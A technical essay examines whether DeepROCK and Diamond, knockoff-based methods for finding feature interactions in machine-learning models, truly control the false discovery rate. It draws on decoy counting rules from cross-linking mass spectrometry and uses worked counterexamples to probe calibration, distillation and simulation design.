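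Only the original pairs can be discoveries. Both methods use the other 1,305 pairs as controls to estimate how many original pairs above a threshold are false. The counting rule comes from Walzthoeni, Claassen and colleagues (2012), who developed it for protein research in *False discovery rate estimation for cross-linked peptides identified by mass spectrometry*. Chen and colleagues write of "guaranteeing FDR control" in the Diamond paper, but neither paper contains a proof for pairs. The proof for single features does not cover pairs, because some false pairs contain no irrelevant feature and many pairs share the same irrelevant feature.

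### Relevant features that do not interact

Suppose that

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where the features are independent with variance 1. The effects add, so the pair of X₁ and X₂ is false. The coin-flip argument applies only to irrelevant features, and here both features are relevant. Y has a covariance of 1 with X₁ and 0 with X₁'s knockoff, so swapping the two changes the distribution of the data. The same is true of X₂. The argument therefore gives no reason why the original pair should score like a pair that contains a knockoff.

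A small network shows how far apart the scores can be. Suppose that the pairwise-coupling layer gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.9 and their knockoffs weights of 0.1, and that a single hidden unit adds the two results. DeepROCK's activation function leaves positive values unchanged, so for positive inputs this network computes a plain sum and contains no interaction. One of DeepROCK's interaction scores multiplies the coupling weights of the two inputs by a factor that depends on the later layers. If all the later weights are 1, this factor is 1 for every version of the pair:

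| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| X₁ and the knockoff of X₂ | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| The knockoff of X₁ and X₂ | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Both knockoffs | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The false original pair scores far above all its controls. As Chen and colleagues note in the DeepROCK paper, a pair of individually important features naturally scores higher than a random pair, even if neither pair interacts. DeepROCK and Diamond therefore correct the scores before counting.

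Both papers formally define true interactions by assuming a set of pairs such that, given these pairs, the response is independent of all the others. If "given these pairs" means given the values of their features, the set must cover both X₁ and X₂ in this example, and the smallest such set contains only the pair (X₁, X₂). The definition would then count this pair as true, but the simulations in both papers count such pairs as false.

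### Pairs that share an irrelevant feature

A pair that contains an irrelevant feature has a valid swap, but it shares that swap with many other pairs. With 30 features, each feature belongs to 29 original pairs. Swapping an irrelevant feature with its knockoff exchanges the scores of all 29 pairs with those of the 29 mixed pairs in which the knockoff replaces the feature.

With the weight-based score above, each original pair scores higher than the corresponding mixed pair exactly when the irrelevant feature has a larger coupling weight than its knockoff. The original pairs therefore win either all 29 comparisons or none, whereas they would usually win between 9 and 20 if the comparisons were independent coin flips. Other scores may make the outcomes less dependent on each other, but nothing guarantees the independence that the single-feature proof requires.

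### A rule from protein research

To find out which proteins touch each other, biochemists treat a sample with a reagent that links nearby parts of proteins. They then cut the proteins into short chains called peptides and record a mass spectrum of each linked pair. Software searches a database for the two peptides that best match each spectrum. To estimate how often these matches are wrong, researchers add decoys to the database, usually reversed sequences that should not occur in the sample.

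In cross-linking mass spectrometry, a match is correct only if both peptides are right, so a false match can contain one or two wrong peptides. One early method reversed both peptides of every possible pair. Fischer and Rappsilber (2017), in *Quirks of Error Estimation in Cross-Linking/Mass Spectrometry*, point out that this does not model matches with one right and one wrong peptide. An analyst who used only double-knockoff pairs as controls would have the same problem, because a relevant feature can raise a pair's score even when its partner is irrelevant.

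The rule of 2012 uses both kinds of control. Peng, Jain and Radivojac (2024), in *An algorithm for decoy-free false discovery rate estimation in XL-MS/MS proteomics*, write it as

(TD − DD) / TT,

where TT, TD and DD are the numbers of matches above a threshold that contain no decoy, exactly one decoy and two decoys.

### Deriving the rule for feature pairs

In Diamond's appendix, Chen and colleagues replace right peptides with "correct" features and decoys with knockoffs. Let K be the number of pairs above the threshold that contain at least one knockoff, and let D be the number of double-knockoff pairs among them. The derivation has four steps:

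1. Consider the pairs that contain no correct feature. Each of their two inputs is assumed to be equally likely to be an original or a knockoff, so the four combinations are equally common.
2. All double-knockoff pairs belong to this group and form one of its four combinations. The group therefore contains about D original pairs, all of them false, and about 3D pairs with a knockoff.
3. The remaining K − 3D pairs with a knockoff join a correct feature to a knockoff. An incorrect original should take the knockoff's place equally often, which gives another K − 3D false original pairs.
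4. The estimated number of false original pairs is D + (K − 3D) = K − 2D.

Suppose 20 original pairs and 7 pairs containing at least one knockoff have scores above the threshold. One of the 7 is a double-knockoff pair. About 3 of the 7 then contain no correct feature, and together they correspond to 1 false original pair. The other 4 correspond to 4 more, so an estimated 5 of the 20 original pairs are false.

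If M is the number of mixed pairs, then K = M + D, and the estimate can also be written as M − D. Lu uses this form in the talk slides *Error-controlled interaction discovery in generic machine learning models*. In the example, this form gives 6 − 1 = 5. If the threshold is so low that all 1,740 pairs exceed it, the estimate is 870 − 435 = 435, which would mean that every original pair is false.

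### What the rule gets right at a fixed threshold

The four steps rely on averages over groups of pairs. For pairs that contain an irrelevant feature, a more exact argument follows from the formula, although neither paper gives it. It requires exchangeable knockoffs, scoring that treats features and knockoffs alike, and a threshold fixed in advance.

Take two features Xᵢ and Xⱼ, and consider the probability that each version of the pair scores above the threshold:

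| Pair | Probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| Xᵢ and Xⱼ | a |
| Xᵢ and the knockoff of Xⱼ | b |
| The knockoff of Xᵢ and Xⱼ | c |
| Both knockoffs | d |

Since the estimate is M − D, these pairs add b + c − d to it on average. If Xⱼ is irrelevant, swapping it with its knockoff does not change the distribution of the data, so a = b and c = d. The average contribution then equals a, the probability that the false original pair exceeds the threshold.

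For example, suppose that Xᵢ is relevant and Xⱼ is not, and that pairs containing Xᵢ exceed the threshold 10% of the time, while pairs containing its knockoff do so 2% of the time. The rule adds 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.10, which is correct. Using only the double-knockoff pair would give 0.02, a fifth of the correct value.

Adding up these contributions shows that the rule is right on average for all pairs that contain an irrelevant feature. The pairs do not have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related.

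### When both features are relevant

If both features are relevant, either swap changes the distribution, and b + c − d may not equal a. The four-step derivation omits these pairs because it divides false pairs into those with one relevant feature and those with none. That division covers every case for peptides, since a match with two correct peptides is correct, but two relevant features can still form a false pair.

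*Rescuing error control in crosslinking mass spectrometry* describes a case that looks similar. If protein A is linked to B, and X to Y, the software may report a false link between A and X. In that match, however, the software has assigned at least one wrong peptide to the spectrum, and it could just as easily have picked a decoy. When two features with additive effects are reported as interacting, neither feature was picked by mistake, and a knockoff would not have been equally likely to be picked in its place.

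In the small network above, the rule can count too few false pairs or too many. At a threshold of 0.5, only the false original pair exceeds the threshold, so the rule counts no false pairs. At 0.05, the two mixed pairs also exceed it, so the rule counts two.

Features that truly interact can also raise the estimate, because their mixed pairs count as evidence of false discoveries even though the original pair is a true one. This is more likely when knockoffs resemble their originals. Suppose that X₁ is independent of both X₂ and X₂'s knockoff, all three have mean 0 and variance 1, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with its knockoff. If the response is X₁X₂ plus noise, the product of X₁ and X₂'s knockoff also has a correlation of 0.6 with X₁X₂, so the network may assign part of the interaction to this mixed pair.

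These two effects work against each other. Suppose that 10 of 30 features are relevant, as in the simulations in both papers, and that 20 of the 45 pairs of relevant features interact. As before, a relevant feature and an irrelevant input (including any knockoff) exceed the threshold together 10% of the time, and two irrelevant inputs do so 2% of the time. The table gives the expected number of false original pairs if two relevant features that do not interact exceed the threshold together 10% or 60% of the time. It also gives the expected estimate, which is the same in both cases.

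| Features in the pair | Number of original pairs | False pairs above the threshold (at 10%) | False pairs above the threshold (at 60%) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both irrelevant | 190 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| One relevant, one irrelevant | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both relevant, interacting | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Both relevant, not interacting | 25 | 2.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Total | 435 | 26.3 | 38.8 | 31.9 |

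The estimate is too high at 10%, which makes the method conservative, and too low at 60%. The error changes sign at about 32%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires false pairs and pairs with knockoffs to have similar score distributions. For pairs with an irrelevant feature, exchangeable knockoffs and symmetric scoring provide the equality needed to count false pairs. For two relevant features that do not interact, the similarity depends on the interaction score, and even perfect knockoffs cannot guarantee it.

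In their simulations, Chen and colleagues found that Diamond tends to overestimate the FDR after it corrects the scores. The mixed pairs of relevant features may be one reason, but the paper does not test this explanation.

### Two denominators

The estimated proportion of false pairs is their estimated number divided by the number of selected pairs, but the formulas printed in the two papers use different denominators. Diamond's divides by the number of original pairs above the threshold, while DeepROCK's divides by the number of all pairs above it, including those with knockoffs.

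In the example with 20 original pairs and 7 pairs with a knockoff, the estimate of 5 false pairs gives:

| Formula | Estimated proportion | Accepted at q = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5/20 = 0.25 | no |
| DeepROCK, as printed | 5/27 ≈ 0.185 | yes |

Diamond's denominator is correct because the analyst reports only the 20 original pairs. With a target of q = 0.2, the printed DeepROCK formula allows an estimated proportion of false pairs of up to 0.25 among the original pairs if no double-knockoff pair exceeds the threshold, and more if some do. An analyst who applies it as printed should expect longer lists with more false pairs.

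### Choosing the threshold from the data

Both methods use the smallest threshold at which the estimated proportion of false pairs is at most q. This favors thresholds where the estimate happens to be low, so a rule that is right on average at a fixed threshold can still underestimate the number of false pairs at the chosen threshold. The counting rule has neither the independent coin flips nor the added 1 that solve this problem for single features.

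Without the added 1, the estimate can be zero. Suppose that all 30 features are irrelevant, the knockoffs are exact, the scoring is symmetric and there are no ties. The pair with the highest score is then equally likely to be any of its four versions, so it is an original pair a quarter of the time. When it is, no pair with a knockoff scores as high, so the estimate at that threshold is zero and the method selects at least this one pair. Every selection is false, so the FDR is at least 0.25 whatever the target. The simulations in the two papers don't include this case, because ten features affect the response in each of their datasets.

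The estimate can also be negative, and a negative estimate meets any target. For example, if 3 original pairs, 1 mixed pair and 2 double-knockoff pairs exceed the threshold, the estimate is 1 − 2 = −1.

Adding 1 to the estimate would make it more cautious but would not restore the proof. Suppose that there are six features. Five are relevant and all interact with one another, which makes ten true pairs. The sixth is irrelevant, but the network always gives some weight to either this feature or its knockoff, with equal probability. The five pairs that contain whichever one it favors score just below the ten true pairs, and all other pairs score zero. At q = 0.1, with the added 1 and Diamond's denominator, there are two possible outcomes:

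- **The network favors the feature.** All 15 original pairs have positive scores, and no pair with a knockoff does. The estimate is 1/15 ≈ 0.07, so the method selects all 15 pairs, of which 5 are false. The false discovery proportion is 1/3.
- **The network favors the knockoff.** Including the five mixed pairs would raise the estimate to 6/10. The method therefore stops above them, where the estimate is 1/10, and selects only the ten true pairs. The false discovery proportion is 0.

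The FDR is the average of 1/3 and 0, or about 0.17, well above the target of 0.1. Yet at a fixed threshold low enough to include all of these pairs, the counting rule without the added 1 is correct on average. Its estimate and the true number of false pairs are each either 0 or 5, and both average 2.5. The rule still fails to control the FDR because it estimates 0 false pairs whenever there are 5.

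### Later criticism in proteomics

Protein researchers have since found several problems with how software uses the counting rule. Fischer and Rappsilber showed that an error rate for individual spectra does not carry over to the conclusions researchers draw from them. In data from a yeast enzyme, an estimated FDR of 5% for spectrum matches became 5.8% for pairs of peptides and 8.4% for pairs of linked positions in the proteins. The rate rises because several spectra often support the same true link, whereas false matches are usually scattered, so merging repeated matches removes more true matches than false. The same can happen if an analyst runs DeepROCK or Diamond several times and merges the lists.

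Fischer and Rappsilber also reported that estimates from short lists are coarse. With 20 original pairs, for example, one more mixed pair changes the estimated proportion by 0.05. They therefore recommend reporting each estimate with the next possible values above and below it.

They also corrected for the number of possible pairs, deriving separate formulas for links where peptide order matters and links where it does not. The two formulas nearly agree for large databases, differing by about 1% with 200 linkable items. Feature pairs are also unordered, but they don't need this correction once the analyst leaves out the pairs that join a feature to its own knockoff, because there are then exactly twice as many possible mixed pairs as double-knockoff pairs.

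Peng and colleagues object that decoy-based estimates can exceed 1 and that the score cut-off varies widely when the target FDR is low. They instead model the scores as a mixture of matches with two correct peptides, one or none, and estimate the FDR from the fitted mixture, without decoys. When they resampled the spectra 50 times, their cut-offs were stable for most datasets, although the decoy method also did well on large ones. Applying their approach to feature pairs would require another mixture component for relevant features that do not interact.

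The most extensive test is *A community audit of error control in crosslinking mass spectrometry*, in which Fischer, Amaral and colleagues (2025) examined twelve software pipelines. They searched data from the bacterium *E. coli* against a database that also contained human proteins, so any match to a human protein was false. Every pipeline had a target FDR of 2%. Some, including Kojak and xiSEARCH, passed. But in XlinkX PD2.5, 35.6% of the matches were known to be false, as were 57.8% of the protein pairs inferred from them. These figures are lower bounds, because the test cannot detect every false match. After the developers revised the software, the figures fell to 3.2% and 9.4%.

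In several pipelines, the decoys no longer resembled the false matches, so the failures do not show that the counting rule is wrong. Known false matches should have been at most half as numerous as decoys, but in four pipelines they were 2 to 14 times as numerous. XlinkX PD2.5 also returned far more matches with two decoys than with one, which would have made the estimated FDR negative. Fischer and colleagues note that matches with one decoy should be at least twice as common as matches with two. The same check is useful for feature pairs when many exceed the threshold. If mixed pairs are less than twice as common as double-knockoff pairs, something is probably wrong with the knockoffs or the scores.

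A second test in the audit more closely resembles the problem of relevant features that do not interact. Fischer and colleagues combined separately recorded data from *E. coli* and another bacterium, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, so proteins from both species were present but links between the species were impossible. Two pipelines, Mango and Scout (DB), had markedly more known false matches in this test than in the one with human proteins, probably because they also use information from outside the individual match, such as whether a protein appears in other matches. This information can favor a genuine protein even in a false pair, much as a main effect can raise the score of a relevant feature in a pair that does not interact.

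An analyst could adapt the test with human proteins by adding simulated features unrelated to the response, but this would check the error count only for pairs that contain an irrelevant feature. Adapting the test with two bacteria would require relevant features that are known not to interact, so the analyst would usually have to simulate the response as well.

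## DeepROCK, which applies the counting rule to a neural network

The DeepROCK paper does not prove that the method controls the FDR for pairs of features, so Chen and colleagues rely on simulations to show this. They added a correction called calibration because, without it, too many of the pairs selected in the simulations were false.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for each of the p features with KnockoffGAN.
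2. Train a network with DeepPINK's pairwise-coupling layer on the features and knockoffs.
3. Compute an interaction score for every pair of the 2p inputs, except the pairs that join a feature to its own knockoff.
4. Calibrate each score by dividing it by a measure of how important the two inputs are individually.
5. Choose the threshold with the counting rule, and select the original pairs that reach it.

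*KnockoffGAN* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) generates knockoffs using four networks: a generator, a network that detects swapped pairs, a stability network that steadies the training, and a power network that discourages knockoffs that resemble their originals. The method assumes no particular feature distribution. In the paper's tests, it matched the Gaussian construction on Gaussian features and outperformed it on non-Gaussian features. DeepROCK would also work with other knockoff generators.

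The coupling layer computes Fⱼ = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ for each feature and its knockoff, as in DeepPINK. The p sums then pass through three hidden layers of ELU units. The ELU function leaves positive values unchanged and replaces a negative value t with eᵗ − 1.

### A score from the network's weights

Chen and colleagues test two interaction scores. For the first, let vⱼₖ be the weight from coupling unit j to unit k in the first hidden layer. Let aₖ be the combined weight of all paths from unit k to the output, which comes from multiplying the later weight matrices. The score for features i and j is

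sᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼ Σₖ vᵢₖvⱼₖaₖ.

For a knockoff, z̃ replaces z. The other weights stay the same because a feature and its knockoff share a coupling unit.

The formula adapts Neural Interaction Detection, with two changes. One is that DeepROCK multiplies the two weights at each hidden unit, while Tsang and colleagues take the smaller one. They wanted a score that responds little when the larger weight grows. If the weights change from 4 and 1 to 8 and 1, the minimum stays at 1, but the product doubles. They compared six ways of averaging the weights, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one.

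DeepROCK also keeps the signs of the weights, so the contributions of different units can cancel, which can be an advantage. In a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, Σₖ vᵢₖvⱼₖaₖ is half the second derivative with respect to Fᵢ and Fⱼ, and it is zero when the two effects add. But an ELU unit is linear for positive inputs and creates no interaction there, yet it still contributes vᵢₖvⱼₖaₖ to the score. A network that computes a plain sum can therefore give two important features a high score.

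### A score from second derivatives

The second score comes from Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which explains a prediction f(x) by comparing it with the prediction at a baseline x′. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

where the derivative is taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α runs from 0 to 1. The contributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

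Since φᵢ is itself a function of the features, one can apply the same method to it and ask how much feature j contributes to φᵢ. For two different features, this gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

with the second derivative at x′ + αβ(x − x′). For f = x₁x₂, a baseline of zero, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6. Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁, Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ each equal 1.5, so they add up to the output.

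Integrating along the path matters because a network can be flat at the data points. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs a high value when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its second derivatives are zero at all four input combinations but nonzero along the path between two of them. In simulations with ten features and 20 interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the strongest interactions faster than Neural Interaction Detection or second derivatives taken only at the data points.

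The method needs a smooth activation function because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. ELU units avoid the problem because they curve for negative inputs.

DeepROCK adds Γᵢⱼ over samples and baselines, but its printed formula differs from the original in two ways. First, it omits the factor αβ, and the omission gives more weight to points near the baseline. The Diamond paper restores this factor. Second, it adds positive and negative values before taking an absolute value, which can hide a real interaction if samples and baselines come from the same data. For a product xᵢxⱼ of independent features, (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) is positive as often as negative, so the sum is close to zero. When samples and baselines come from the same data, the corresponding single-feature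 formula always gives zero, because the contribution along the path from x′ to x is the negative of the contribution along the reverse path. An analyst can avoid both cancellations by averaging over the baselines for each sample and taking the absolute value before adding over samples.

### Calibration

The counting rule did not control the FDR when Chen and colleagues applied it directly to either score. They suspect this is because pairs of important features can score high even when the features do not interact. The second-derivative score would be zero for an exactly additive function, but a trained network only approximates one. Features that share hidden units usually produce some curvature, which tends to be larger when both features have large weights.

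The calibrated score is

Sᵢⱼ = |sᵢⱼ| / √|sᵢsⱼ|,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the importance scores of the two inputs. The weight-based version uses DeepPINK's score, sⱼ = zⱼwⱼ with wⱼ = Σₖ vⱼₖaₖ. The second-derivative version uses Integrated Gradients.

How well this works depends on how the spurious part of the score grows with the importance of the two features. The table shows three ways a spurious score of 0.1 for two features of importance 1 can grow as their importance rises to 4.

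| Growth of the spurious score | Before calibration, importance 1 | Before calibration, importance 4 | After calibration, importance 1 | After calibration, importance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the square root of the product | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| As the product | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Calibration cancels growth in the score that is proportional to the square root of the product. If the score is proportional to the product, calibration only reduces this growth, and the more important pair still scores four times as high. If the score does not grow with the product, calibration overcorrects and gives higher scores to pairs of unimportant features.

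The weight-based score of a pair usually grows as the product of its two features' importances. Doubling all the weights vⱼₖ of a feature doubles both its importance and the score of every pair that contains it. The small additive network from the discussion of the counting rule, with coupling weights of 0.9 for the features and 0.1 for their knockoffs, shows the result.

| Pair | Before calibration | After calibration |
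|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| One feature and the other's knockoff | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Both knockoffs | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The false original pair scored nine times as high as a mixed pair before calibration, and it still scores three times as high afterwards.

Calibration can also create spuriously high scores. As in DeepPINK, wⱼ can be close to zero for a feature that matters, and dividing by it inflates the score of every pair that contains the feature.

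### What the knockoff controls for

The weight-based formula shows how the coupling layer limits the controls. Replacing feature j with its knockoff changes only one factor, from zⱼ to z̃ⱼ. If sᵢⱼ is the score of the original pair, the mixed pair therefore scores

sᵢⱼ × z̃ⱼ/zⱼ.

This holds whether or not i and j interact, and the ratio is the same for every partner i. After calibration, the scores differ by a factor of √|z̃ⱼ/zⱼ|.

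The second-derivative score has a similar property. At every point, the second derivative with respect to xᵢ and x̃ⱼ is z̃ⱼ/zⱼ times the one with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ. The scores differ for only one other reason: the formula also multiplies by the input's distance from its baseline, and x̃ⱼ has different values from xⱼ.

A knockoff therefore tests whether feature j predicts the response better than its copy does. This is a suitable control for pairs with an irrelevant feature, even after calibration, because calibration treats features and knockoffs alike. But if both features are relevant, the mixed pair scores lower than the original pair even when the two effects only add, so the comparison provides no separate evidence about the interaction.

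The method can still exclude such pairs, depending on how their scores compare with those of true interactions. Suppose that six features are relevant and that ten of their 15 pairs interact. Each of the six has a coupling weight of 0.9, its knockoff has a weight of 0.1, and pairs with an irrelevant feature score zero. If the interacting pairs have calibrated scores of 3, their 20 mixed pairs score 1. At q = 0.2, there are two possible outcomes:

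- **The five non-interacting pairs score 0.8.** A threshold low enough to include them also includes the 20 mixed pairs, which raises the estimate above the target. The method selects only the ten true pairs.
- **The five non-interacting pairs score 1.5.** No pair with a knockoff scores as high, so the estimate is zero. The method selects all 15 pairs, and a third of them are false.

In the first case, the mixed pairs of the true interactions happen to keep the false pairs out. They would also keep out any weaker true interaction with a score below 1, which reduces power.

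### The ten test functions

Chen and colleagues simulated 20,000 samples of 30 independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, and used half for training and half for testing. They computed the response from the ten functions that Tsang and colleagues had used, and repeated each experiment 20 times with new data and a newly trained network. The target false discovery rate was q = 0.2.

The table leaves out most of the absolute value signs in the original formulas because they make no difference for positive features. The true pairs include every pair within a larger interacting group.

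| | Function | Relevant features | True pairs | Pairs of relevant features that do not interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | π^(x₁x₂)√(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀)√(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇ | 9 | 11 | 25 |
| F₂ | π^(x₁x₂)√(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(0.5x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅ + 1) − (x₉/(1 + x₁₀))√(x₇/(1 + x₈)) − x₂x₇ | 9 | 11 | 25 |
| F₃ | exp(abs(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂x₃ − x₃^(2x₄) + log(x₄² + x₅² + x₇² + x₈²) + x₉ + 1/(1 + x₁₀²) | 9 | 9 | 27 |
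| F₄ | F₃ + (x₁x₄)² | 9 | 10 | 26 |
| F₅ | 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄ + x₅) + abs(x₆ + x₇) + x₈x₉x₁₀ | 10 | 8 | 37 |
| F₆ | exp(x₁x₂ + 1) − exp(x₃ + x₄ + 1) + cos(x₅ + x₆ − x₈) + √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| F₇ | (arctan x₁ + arctan x₂)² + max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0) − 1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²) + (x₇/(1 + x₉))⁵ + x₁ + … + x₁₀ | 10 | 14 | 31 |
| F₈ | x₁x₂ + 2^(x₃ + x₅ + x₆) + 2^(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₇) + sin(x₇ sin(x₈ + x₉)) + arccos(0.9x₁₀) | 10 | 12 | 33 |
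| F₉ | tanh(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)√x₅ + exp(x₅ + x₆) + log((x₆x₇x₈)² + 1) + x₉x₁₀ + 1/(1 + x₁₀) | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| F₁₀ | sinh(x₁ + x₂) + arccos(tanh(x₃ + x₅ + x₇)) + cos(x₄ + x₅) + sec(x₇x₉) | 7 | 6 | 15 |

The paper describes the first ten features as relevant, but six of the functions use only seven or nine of them. Every function has at least 15 pairs of relevant features that do not interact, so the simulations test the case that the single-feature proof does not cover.

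The range of the features causes some problems. Tsang and colleagues let them vary between −1 and 1 for all functions except F₁. When the features lie between 0 and 1, abs(x₆ + x₇) equals x₆ + x₇, so this pair in F₅ no longer interacts. The same is true of x₃ and x₆ in F₇, because the maximum never takes effect. If the list of true pairs follows the functions as written, it wrongly includes both pairs. In F₁, x₉/x₁₀ becomes very large when x₁₀ is close to zero and has no finite mean, so a few samples can dominate training.

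Independent features also make the knockoffs easy to construct, since drawing a new uniform value for each feature would give exact knockoffs. The simulations therefore don't show how DeepROCK performs with correlated features, which are harder because their knockoffs are less accurate. Also, when x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, x₁x₂ resembles x₁², so a network can represent a nonlinear main effect as an interaction.

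### Ranking, error rate and power

Calibration barely changed the AUC, which measures how well the scores ranked the pairs, except on F₇ with the weight-based score, where it made the ranking worse. This function was already difficult for Neural Interaction Detection, which had an AUC of 0.84 with an ordinary network. Ten of its 14 interacting pairs interact only through the term with x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈, which on average differs from −1 by about 0.004. All ten features also have main effects. Calibration divides the weak scores of these pairs by the features' large importance, which may rank them below pairs of irrelevant features.

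A method can have a high AUC without separating interacting pairs from additive ones, because most of the 435 original pairs contain an irrelevant feature. For F₁, a ranking that placed all 25 non-interacting pairs of relevant features above the 11 true ones would still have an AUC of 0.94. Even a perfect ranking does not ensure a low error rate. If all 36 pairs of relevant features score higher than every pair with a knockoff, the estimate is zero and the method selects at least these 36, so the false discovery proportion is 25/36 ≈ 0.69 or more.

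Both scores had nearly perfect power without calibration but failed to control the FDR. Calibration brought the FDR well below 0.2 for both. The scores of true interactions must therefore have been far enough above those of additive pairs in these functions. The low FDR also suggests that the method could select more pairs and still meet the target. Calibration may contribute to the method selecting fewer pairs than it could, because it brings the scores of mixed pairs closer to those of the original pairs.

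Chen and colleagues also found that adding the coupling layer gave much higher power while the FDR stayed under control, which agrees with the DeepPINK results for single features. In an ordinary network, each knockoff has its own weights to the hidden units, so a mixed pair's score is not a fixed multiple of the original pair's. The coupling layer removes this flexibility but makes the comparison between each feature and its knockoff clearer.

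The second-derivative score had much higher power and a lower FDR than the weight-based score. Chen and colleagues do not determine why. One possibility is that hidden units that act linearly add nothing to the second derivatives but still count toward the weight-based score as evidence of an interaction.

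## Diamond, which removes single-feature effects by regression

DeepROCK corrects an interaction score by dividing it by the importance of the two features. Diamond uses a regression to predict each score from its two features separately, then keeps the part that the regression can't explain. Chen, Jiang, Noble and Lu call this step distillation. Distillation needs only a table of scores, so it works with any model that supplies one, including models that are not neural networks. The other steps are the same as in DeepROCK, from generating the knockoffs to choosing the threshold with the counting rule.

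The method went through several versions. *Error-controlled interaction discovery in deep neural networks* describes Diamond only for neural networks and calls the correction "calibration". The first version of the longer preprint covered boosted trees, factorization machines and one kind of neural network. A later version added three more kinds of neural network and introduced the term "distillation". *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in September 2025, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*.

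### The model of a score

Diamond treats the interaction score that a method reports for inputs i and j as a sum:

eᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + gᵢ(eᵢ) + gⱼ(eⱼ) + b(Iᵢⱼ) + εᵢⱼ.

The first term, sᵢⱼ, is the interaction the analyst wants to find. The next two terms use the functions gᵢ and gⱼ to convert eᵢ and eⱼ, the importance scores of the single inputs, to the scale of the interaction scores. The term b is a bias that makes some inputs score high whatever the model predicts, and Iᵢⱼ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which two inputs form the pair. The last term is random noise.

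The regression chooses g and b to minimize

Σ wᵢⱼ (eᵢⱼ − gᵢ(eᵢ) − gⱼ(eⱼ) − b(Iᵢⱼ))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and wᵢⱼ is a weight. Chen and colleagues use a generalized additive model, a regression that adds up one smooth curve for each explanatory variable. The distilled score is the residual, i.e., the reported score minus the fitted value. If a pair has a score of 1.2 and the regression attributes 0.5 to one feature and 0.3 to the other, the distilled score is 0.4. The residual includes the noise as well as the interaction, because the regression has no way to separate them.

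### What the regression removes

An additive regression removes a spurious score completely only if that score is a sum of two single-feature terms. For example, suppose that 10 of 30 features are relevant and have an importance of 0.9, while the other 20 features and all 30 knockoffs have an importance of 0.1. No features interact, so every score is spurious. The table shows the scores before and after distillation with equal weights, for three ways a spurious score could depend on the importance of the two inputs.

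| Spurious score | Two relevant features | One relevant feature | No relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the importances | 1.80 → 0 | 1.00 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 |
| Square root of their product | 0.90 → 0.29 | 0.30 → −0.05 | 0.10 → 0.01 |
| Product | 0.81 → 0.46 | 0.09 → −0.08 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In the first row, distillation works perfectly. In the third row, the 45 pairs of relevant features still score far above every pair that contains a knockoff. At a threshold of 0.46, the counting rule therefore estimates zero false pairs, and the method selects all 45 pairs, which are all false. The same happens in the second row, where DeepROCK's calibration would have worked perfectly.

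In effect, distillation applies the four-term check for an interaction to the scores instead of the function. In the third row, 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.64, so the scores are not additive, even though the features' effects on the response are. The weight-based score behaves much like the scores in this row, because it usually grows as the product of the two importances.

Distillation also removes part of any real interaction. Suppose all 45 pairs of the ten relevant features interact and score 1, and all other pairs score 0. The regression attributes some of this to the ten features individually, which reduces the score of each interacting pair to 0.72. Pairs whose features have many interacting partners lose the most, while a pair whose features interact with nothing else keeps almost its whole score.

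One advantage over calibration is that distillation does not divide by anything, so a relevant feature whose importance score happens to be near zero can't inflate the scores of all its pairs.

### One importance value per feature

The formula has a separate function gᵢ for each input, but the preprint's importance formulas sum over all samples, leaving one value of eᵢ per input. The regression evaluates gᵢ only at that value, so gᵢ(eᵢ) is a single number and the shape of gᵢ doesn't matter.

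The bias b adds another ambiguity. If b could be any function of the pair, it could fit every score exactly, leaving residuals of zero. In an additive model, b instead contributes one number for each of the two inputs. The regression then can't distinguish an importance term of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 from an importance term of 0.2 and a bias of 0.4. Using the same curve g for all inputs would not change the residuals, because the separate biases could offset any difference.

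This does not harm the distilled scores, because Diamond subtracts only the total. But it means that, without a smoothing penalty, the regression fits one number per input, or 60 numbers for 1,770 pairs when there are 30 features. The importance scores then affect the result only through the weights, so leaving them out of the formula while keeping the same weights would give the same residuals.

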